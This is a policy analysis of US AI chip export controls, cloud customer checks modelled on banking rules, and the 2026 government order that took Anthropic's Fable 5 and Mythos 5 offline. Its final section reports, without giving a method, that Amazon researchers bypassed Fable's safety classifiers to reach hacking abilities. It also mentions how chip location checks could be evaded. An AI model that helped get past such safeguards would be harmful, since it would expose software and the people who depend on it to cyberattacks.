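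This is compatible with McGuire's figures, because market share doesn't measure quantity. If a country makes 20 chips a year and imports 80, a fall in imports to 20 raises the domestic share from 20 to 50 percent without any increase in local production. The equipment figures are better evidence of real growth, but CSIS thinks those sales were probably for older kinds of chip rather than the advanced ones AI needs.

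The argument also mixes up two policies. Limits on chips help Huawei by removing its competition, while limits on chipmaking machines hurt it by stopping its suppliers from making better chips. McGuire's evidence that Huawei has stalled mostly supports the limits on machines, and CSIS's evidence that customers have switched mostly counts against the limits on chips. Someone could accept both findings and favour selling China chips while withholding the machines, which is close to what the Trump administration tried with the H200.

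Beijing's response suggests that this came too late. After China refused the H20, Washington approved better chips, and Beijing mostly refused those too. Brookings' explanation is that, after the H20, Chinese officials expected the United States to cut off any chip their companies came to rely on. That fits better than McGuire's view that refusing the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips approved. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that frequent policy changes made planning difficult for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

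Several things would help settle the dispute:

- Huawei's actual output in 2026 and 2027, measured in computing power and not market share. If it is well above McGuire's 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's, the limits are losing their effect.
- The price of smuggled chips. If domestic chips become good substitutes, the premium should disappear.
- The lag as models need more computing power. If chips are the real constraint, it should grow.

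The evidence so far suggests that the limits have slowed China for several years, but they could still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years.

### Who has paid

Only one of the costs comes with a large figure from a company's accounts:

| Who bears the cost | Best available evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.5 billion write-off on the H20 in 2025 | Company accounts |
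| American makers of chip equipment | Sales to China growing more slowly than they would have | Companies' statements to CSIS |
| Buyers in third countries | New licence requirements in five countries | Text of the rule, no cost estimate |
| Civilian users in China | Smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the normal price | News investigations |
| Universities in China | Purchases through uncredentialed suppliers | Procurement records, no cost estimate |
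| Compliance staff | New posts and new checks | Company and law-firm statements, no cost estimate |

Nvidia's write-off covers stock and orders it could no longer use, not the sales it lost later. Those lost sales could be much larger, since China brought in 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the limits. But Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so many of the chips it could not sell in China went to other customers. Its net loss is therefore smaller than its lost Chinese sales, and part of that is due to Beijing's refusals rather than American law.

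The exemption for American-owned buyers may cost third countries more than the paperwork does. A Malaysian data-centre company must now wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby can receive the same chips with only a report from the exporter. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured any lost business, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was still reviewing it.

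Whether Chinese civilians count as bystanders depends on the purpose of the limits. A hospital in Chengdu that can't buy enough computing power to read its scans is a bystander if the aim is to hold back China's armed forces, but part of the target if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI generally, as McGuire describes it. Officials have given both reasons. No study seems to have measured what Chinese hospitals, small companies or students have gone without.

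The same is true of universities. Most of the institutions that C4ADS found buying restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, so they are poor examples of innocent users. A university without such ties faces the same restriction, but would not appear in C4ADS's data if it had given up the research.

Complying with the limits costs companies money, but no one has measured how much. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence, and had a worldwide team checking sales. Exporters also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and Megaspeed's history suggests this is difficult even for a very rich company.

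### How location checks on chips would work

The Chip Security Act is meant to track where chips end up after export, which the exporter may not know when it ships them. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options for checking location include inspections, statements by the company that owns the chip, and automatic location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose a requirement.

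A ping can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

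The location check can reliably rule out China for chips far from the border, but it works poorly for chips nearby. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's answer within about a millisecond to rule China out. A congested network delays the answer and makes a lawful chip look farther away than it is. Smugglers can't make a chip in Shenzhen answer faster than light, but if they extracted its secret key, they could use it to answer from a computer in Singapore.

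False alarms would be less of a problem here than in checks on customers, because smuggling is common. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If the same share of a million chips had been smuggled, a check that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 27,000 smuggled chips and 9,700 lawful ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be correct. In the earlier example of a company looking for malicious customers, with the same error rates, about 1 percent of alarms were correct. However, the requirement would apply only to new exports, so it would not find chips already in China.

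Lawful buyers would have to keep their chips online to answer pings, or else admit inspectors. That is a small burden for a commercial data centre but a larger one for a bank or laboratory that keeps its machines offline for security. Exporters would have to report any chip that someone had moved or tampered with. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, points out that the bill describes inspections as "periodic", so a smuggler with advance notice could hide any violations first.

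The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, but Huang said in his statement that Nvidia has already deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to believe.

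The other objection, from a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google, is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the US government. Nobody has measured how many sales chipmakers would lose, but the objection is plausible, since the Chinese authorities cited security concerns when they told companies not to buy the H20. Buyers elsewhere may be less suspicious, particularly if the chip reveals only its distance from a server and nothing about its work.

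A location check could have shown within days whether the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did not find were still in Southeast Asia. It would not have shown who was using the other 86,000, because a chip in an approved building in Malaysia passes the check even when a company in Beijing is renting it.

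## Would identity checks on computing customers catch the right people?

To stop a company in Beijing from renting chips in Malaysia, someone has to find out who the renter is. Several American measures, modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, give that job to data centres and cloud companies. Such checks would probably identify most of the large Chinese renters, because few of them have tried to hide. The checks would be much less effective against customers who do hide, and extending them to small customers could repeat the worst results of the banking rules.

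### Renting chips that nobody may sell you

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, could not legally have imported Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But it used about 2,300 of them in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science, according to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent company is one-third owned by a blacklisted Chinese firm, according to PC Gamer's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech itself was not on the blacklist and its access was legal, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

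It was legal because export law covers moving things, and nobody had moved a chip to China. BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Other rentals are much larger. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion (The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). Reuters reported that Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware. Checking where Aolani has its headquarters would do little to identify who wanted the chips.

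ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is over a third of its total for China and more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The figure is very rough because it includes a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and all four big American cloud companies that ChinaTalk asked refused to say how much they rent to Chinese firms.

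This computing power seems useful for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that it is much use for such runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building.

### The proposals and where they stand

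| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Makes American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Never made final |
| H200 licence conditions, January 2026 | Make Chinese buyers vet their own customers, including remote ones | In force, but with few sales |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS require licences for remote access | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, not the Senate |
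| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud providers report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access | Requires a licence when a data centre abroad supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The 2024 proposal was the broadest. Cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. The proposal set no minimum purchase and covered free trials. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have had to answer questions too.

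A separate part of the proposal required providers to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department put off defining a large model. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. In 2026, ChinaTalk was still urging the department to adopt the identity checks.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network, and leave BIS to decide which items, countries and uses to cover. The act would therefore not restrict anyone by itself. As of mid-November, only the House had passed it, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

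IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious customers, which is legally risky under existing privacy law. That is narrower than the description given by Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, who said it would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities.

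BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued without waiting for Congress, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers and anyone in an arms-embargoed country who indirectly owns or controls those customers. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case rather than ban these rentals.

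The BIS rule controls chip exports, so it doesn't cover chips that an American company buys and installs in Ohio. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centres, which is the best argument for passing it now that the BIS rule exists.

### What the banking rules cost

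Banks and other financial institutions spent about $274 billion worldwide in 2022 on checking customers and reporting suspicious payments, by the compliance industry's own estimate. Yet these checks and reports help recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1 percent of it, probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, gave a higher figure in its 2016 report *Does Crime Still Pay?*, which found that European governments permanently confiscated about 1.1 percent.

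Lawful customers have also been harmed by de-risking, in which a bank drops a whole group of customers instead of working out which of them are dangerous. In an invented example, a remittance firm, which sends migrants' wages home, earns its bank $20,000 a year. Checking the firm costs $5,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is laundering money and will cost the bank a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so the bank loses an average of $35,000 a year by keeping the account and will close it, even though 999 in 1,000 such firms are honest.

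Barclays announced in 2013 that it would close the accounts of most of its remittance customers in Britain, including Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Dahabshiil had to go to court to keep its account open long enough to find another bank. In a World Bank survey two years later, 28 percent of remittance companies said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45 percent of their agents.

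Charities had similar trouble. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which lobbies for them, surveyed American non-profits working abroad and found that two thirds had difficulties with banks. Most of these were delays, extra fees and demands for documents. About 6 percent had lost an account.

All these figures come from the people affected, who may blame the rules for closures that had other causes. The US Government Accountability Office asked the banks instead, and estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of the customers who lost accounts were presumably laundering money, but nobody knows how many.

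### Do the banking rules reduce crime?

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) argues that anti-money-laundering rules have almost no effect. Pol compared the money authorities recover, about $3 billion a year, with the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make. He concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times more than authorities recover.

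The low recovery rate is hard to dispute, but Pol's conclusion about crime doesn't follow from it. If the rules make some crimes too risky or expensive to be worth committing, the income from those crimes never exists and can't appear in either of Pol's totals. To cover $274 billion of compliance costs, the rules would have to prevent roughly $9 of crime for every $100 that still takes place, which is a demanding standard but not an absurd one. This estimate uses Pol's figures and assumes that each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm.

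Joras Ferwerda (2009) compared countries and found less crime where anti-money-laundering policy was stronger, particularly where governments cooperated across borders. This is weak evidence that criminals respond to such policy, because countries with strong policies also tend to have better police and courts.

*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, provides better evidence. After Colombia tightened its anti-money-laundering rules in 2008, bank deposits fell in towns with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less in other places, and small companies that borrowed from them invested less and employed fewer people. The rules changed where drug money went, and they harmed businesses that had nothing to do with drugs. But traffickers who stop using banks can keep cash or buy land, so the study doesn't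 establish that trafficking fell.

Pol is therefore right that the banking rules have not justified their cost, but that does not prove, as Pol claims, that they do nothing. Identity checks on computing customers would likely have the same problem, because a data centre can easily count the customers it refuses but not the training runs the checks prevent.

### Why computing might be different

A bank has to check millions of ordinary people because a terrorist's account looks much like a student's. Egan and Heim argue that computing is different because very few customers buy enough of it to train a frontier model, so the checks can start at a high threshold and exempt everyone below it.

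Identity checks make economic sense for large computing customers. A customer who rents 1,000 chips at $3 an hour pays about $26 million a year, so a provider can easily afford to spend $50,000 investigating them. It couldn't afford that for someone who spends $50 a month, and banks have this problem with most of their accounts. The market is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But much of the rest belongs to smaller companies, which ChinaTalk considers the least understood source of chips for Chinese renters.

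The November rule uses a threshold of this kind, equal to about 760 H100s. The table compares it with some real customers, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk does.

| Customer | Approximate H100-equivalents | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, through a reseller | 10, for a month | About 1 percent |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 8 times |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 49 times |
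| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 118 times |

Tencent's chips come from a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider, according to Tan. All three companies are far above the threshold, and none hid its name from the data centre it rented from. It is easy to identify customers like these, but harder to decide whether to allow the rental. Almost no hospital, university department or small business rents 760 H100s at once, so Egan and Heim are right that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone.

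But a high threshold suits only one of governments' purposes. The executive order behind the 2024 identity checks was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. A hacker needs only one cheap server, so checks aimed at hackers have to cover every customer, and the base-rate problem then applies in full.

### How a customer could stay below the threshold or out of sight

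Most of the ways around a check on computing customers are familiar from banking.

**Shell companies.** A customer can set up a company whose owners are hard to trace and rent computing through it. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that create companies for other people. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none, though most of the firms were supposed to check. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to the government, so a foreign data centre has no official way to find out who owns a company in Delaware.

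Shell companies are less useful for a very large order, because they need outside money and a seller can ask where it comes from. Megaspeed had very little cash before it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A seller that checked only its registration would have found a Singapore company, but asking who was paying would have given the seller good reason to stop.

A renter can split an order among several data centres to stay under the threshold, as bank customers split deposits. The November rule partly addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 chips and stay under the threshold at every provider, because no provider can see what the others have rented out.

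Training one model across ten distant sites is slow and difficult, though Tan thinks foreign developers could do it to hide the size of a project. Running a finished model for millions of users is much easier to split across sites, since each site can answer its own share of requests. A rule to limit how widely China can use its models would need a central record of rentals, and none of the proposals would clearly create one.

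Identity checks can miss customers who buy through resellers. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips (3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*). At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would pay for about ten chips for a month. Amazon would have seen Yunda's name and not the university's. The 2024 proposal would have made resellers check their own customers, but buyers could then go to the least careful reseller. One purchase this small probably isn't worth pursuing if the aim is to limit frontier training, but a hundred resellers with a hundred such customers each would be.

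The most serious problem for the threshold is that the computing needed to train a model is falling, because no one has to cheat to take advantage of it. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100. A Chinese company could therefore rent 760 chips, just under the limit, and train a model of that size in about five months without a licence or a shell company.

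INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks if they ran as efficiently as the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used, because they are more than twice as powerful in total. Tan plays them down as orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, which is true of the largest models today.

It also gets easier every year to train a capable model without reaching the threshold. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 20,000 H100s for three months today would take fewer than 760 for the same period a little over three years from now. Lowering the threshold at the same pace would keep such models covered, but it would bring in more and more ordinary customers. Keeping it fixed makes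 sense only if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else rather than from what a model can do. That may be roughly right for military competition with China, but a model that could help someone build a pathogen would be just as dangerous three years later.

Egan and Heim's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years and for the largest projects. A threshold is a stopgap, much like the encryption controls, and someone has to keep revising it.

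### Who would fail an honest check

Even if every customer told the truth and every provider checked carefully, some lawful customers would lose access, because the November rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent is, not on what the company has done. INF Tech says it works on finance and health. A medical-imaging company in Singapore with a Chinese parent would need the same licence as a supplier to the Chinese army if it rented as much computing power. The list of arms-embargoed countries also includes Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti, although few organisations there could afford 760 H100s.

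Companies with complicated ownership would have trouble too. A start-up owned by several investment funds may not know who all the funds' investors are, and would find it hard to prove that none of them is a Chinese company with some indirect control. A large cloud provider can pay lawyers to work through this, but a small data centre may turn the start-up away.

That would be de-risking, and the way the rule counts computing power could encourage it. The law firm Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", but another firm, Morrison Foerster, writes of the total supplied to "companies" with Chinese headquarters. If providers have to add all such customers together, 80 small Chinese-owned firms renting ten H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. The simplest response would be to stop serving Chinese-owned firms. BIS is taking comments until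 January 2027 and could easily clarify whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined.

Tan notes that providers bear most of the cost of vetting customers, which could push foreign providers to switch from American chips to Chinese hardware, though China currently has few AI chips to spare for export. American limits on encryption exports similarly created an opportunity for Brokat.

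Checks on all customers, as in the 2024 proposal, would exclude a different group, those who lack identification or have reason to withhold it. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Most are not trying to rent servers, but refugees and stateless people who work as programmers might be. An exiled journalist who runs a website may have a passport but good reason not to give a copy to a hosting company.

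### What everyone else would have to reveal

With a high threshold, checking names intrudes little on privacy. A few hundred or a few thousand organisations would hand over ownership records and their directors' passports, which most of them already give to their banks. Without a threshold, cloud companies would hold identity records for many millions of people, and hackers would have a strong reason to steal them.

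Checking what customers do with the chips is more intrusive. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show someone. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, and it also trains chatbots. A cloud provider can't tell from ByteDance's name which of the two a particular group of chips is for, so it would have to take the company's word or look at what the chips are running. Tan says cloud companies have the technical ability to monitor what customers run but generally don't, partly to protect customers' privacy.

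A provider may be able to tell that a customer is training a large model without reading the customer's data. Training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, whereas the work of running a recommendation system rises and falls with the number of people online. But ByteDance also has to train its recommendation system, and that could look a lot like training a chatbot. A bank or drug company that trains its own models would produce similar patterns, and would have to explain its unreleased work to a supplier that may also be a competitor.

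The Cloud Security Act could affect ordinary customers more than the November rule does, even though it is voluntary. American law generally stops cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process. The bill would make an exception for suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Providers would risk little by reporting an innocent customer, but could be called before a congressional committee for failing to report a guilty one. American banks face the same incentives. They now file several million suspicious-activity reports a year and generally may not tell the customer.

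## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public version stayed off for 18 days. Nobody has shown that this stopped an attack, and the weakness that prompted the order looks minor on the public evidence. But other AI companies learned that the government can take a model off the market with a private letter.

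### From release to withdrawal

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic relied mainly on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block or reroute dangerous requests, to stop users from accessing its hacking abilities.

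| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump sets up a voluntary review of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11–12 June | Amazon and other companies warn officials about Fable |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
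| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and competes with it, so its motives are hard to judge.

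Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 pm.

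On 26 June a second letter allowed selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained under export control. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

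### What the two sides say

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version, in which a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware.

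Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not say what the threat was. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours.

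These two accounts are mostly compatible, though Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that they can't both be true (*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). If Anthropic had heard only a verbal description of a weakness it thought minor, it might well have kept Fable online, and officials could fairly call that a refusal.

The disagreements are about how serious the weakness was and what officials said before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew about the release and did not object, but Sherman and colleagues cite an official who said the administration had tried to get the company to delay it.

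Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. The closest to an outside opinion is from Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so her opinion is somewhat less independent.

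### How dangerous Mythos was

Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, is the best guide to the size of the risk. It examined Mythos Preview, an earlier version from April, and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. If the trend continued, other models would match it in about seven months, so even a perfect control on Mythos would have delayed attackers by roughly that long. Mythos 5 was newer and may have been further ahead.

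Krikorian cites a smaller difference. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

More than 100 security experts told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. The company has a commercial reason to praise its product, and many of the experts use such models at work and wanted access restored.

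The government had good reason to care about Fable's safeguards, since only they kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. But getting past one safeguard does not unlock all of those abilities. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The US government, the British institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal bypass.

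Anthropic also gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Fable had written one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic has a stake in the results and ran these tests itself, but a false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government have seen the same report and could repeat the tests.

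### Who lost access

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered all foreign nationals except permanent US residents, and the shutdown covered everyone. Axios notes that Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, so nearly all the people who lost access to Fable were bystanders.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality because people can open an account with little more than an email address. A VPN hides a customer's location, and location does not reveal citizenship, since a foreign engineer may work in San Francisco. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every customer's nationality, a much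 broader identity check than any rule aimed at large buyers of computing power would require.

Anthropic said it had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This figure probably includes everyone who could have used Fable, whether or not they did, because it had been out for only three days. Nobody has published the number of actual users. Users could still use Anthropic's older models, so most of them lost only Fable's improvements over those models.

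Cyber defenders lost more. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Other organisations in the programme, including foreign ones, waited longer.

It is hard to estimate how many repairs this delayed. With Mythos Preview, the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had been patched. Krikorian, who gives these figures, says the shortage is of people to sort and fix the flaws. Defenders had about 1,500 known flaws to work on while Mythos 5 was off, so if that is right, losing the model for two weeks probably delayed fewer repairs than the number of discoveries suggests. It would still have slowed teams that used the model to write and test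 patches.

Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. The company has not said how many there were. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, claimed a more serious loss. It said each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Legion was suing the government, so it had an incentive to emphasize the harm. Fable had existed for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so Legion can't have depended on it for long. But a young company may still have built its plans around a model it had just paid to use.

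Allied governments also learned that the US government could cut off an American model overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on relations with Europe, and the R Street Institute both expect this to push other countries towards their own AI or other suppliers. That is plausible, given how Chinese officials reacted to repeated changes in the chip limits, but neither group offers evidence that any country has switched because of the June order.

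### What the 18 days prevented

The government has not named any attack that the order stopped or published the assessment behind the order. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to stop people from doing what Amazon's researchers had done, because people could have used another model. Krikorian notes that at about the time of the ban, Chinese companies released two capable models that anyone could download.

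A better defence of the order is that officials could not be sure on that Friday whether a worse bypass existed. They had a report from a credible company, the safeguards were on an unusually capable model, and briefly switching off a three-day-old product would do most users little harm. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts examined the report. It is a weaker defence of an order with no end date or stated conditions for lifting it, and it does not explain why every foreign national had to lose access.

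The order also produced concessions. Anthropic trained a stricter filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. These may be the main benefit. But Anthropic says it had already been working with officials for ten weeks on the 2 June executive order, so it might have agreed to much of this without a shutdown.

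### Is using a model remotely an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on its servers and the customer receives only the answer. Export law mostly covers goods, software and technical knowledge that reach a foreign country or person, so it is unclear whether the law covers that exchange.

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export rules lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS often sends is-informed letters about chip sales to China, but those usually concern specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal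 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control:

- **The model weights.** These are the numbers that make up the model, and they fit export law best. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with them probably receives controlled technology. An ordinary customer never sees them.
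- **The answers.** The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but most answers would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what Anthropic understood the order to cover, and the legal argument for it is the weakest.

To apply export controls to a foreign national inside the United States, the government has to show a "deemed export", which requires the release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing also put remote use outside the export rules. Congress would have little need for the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already regulate remote use.

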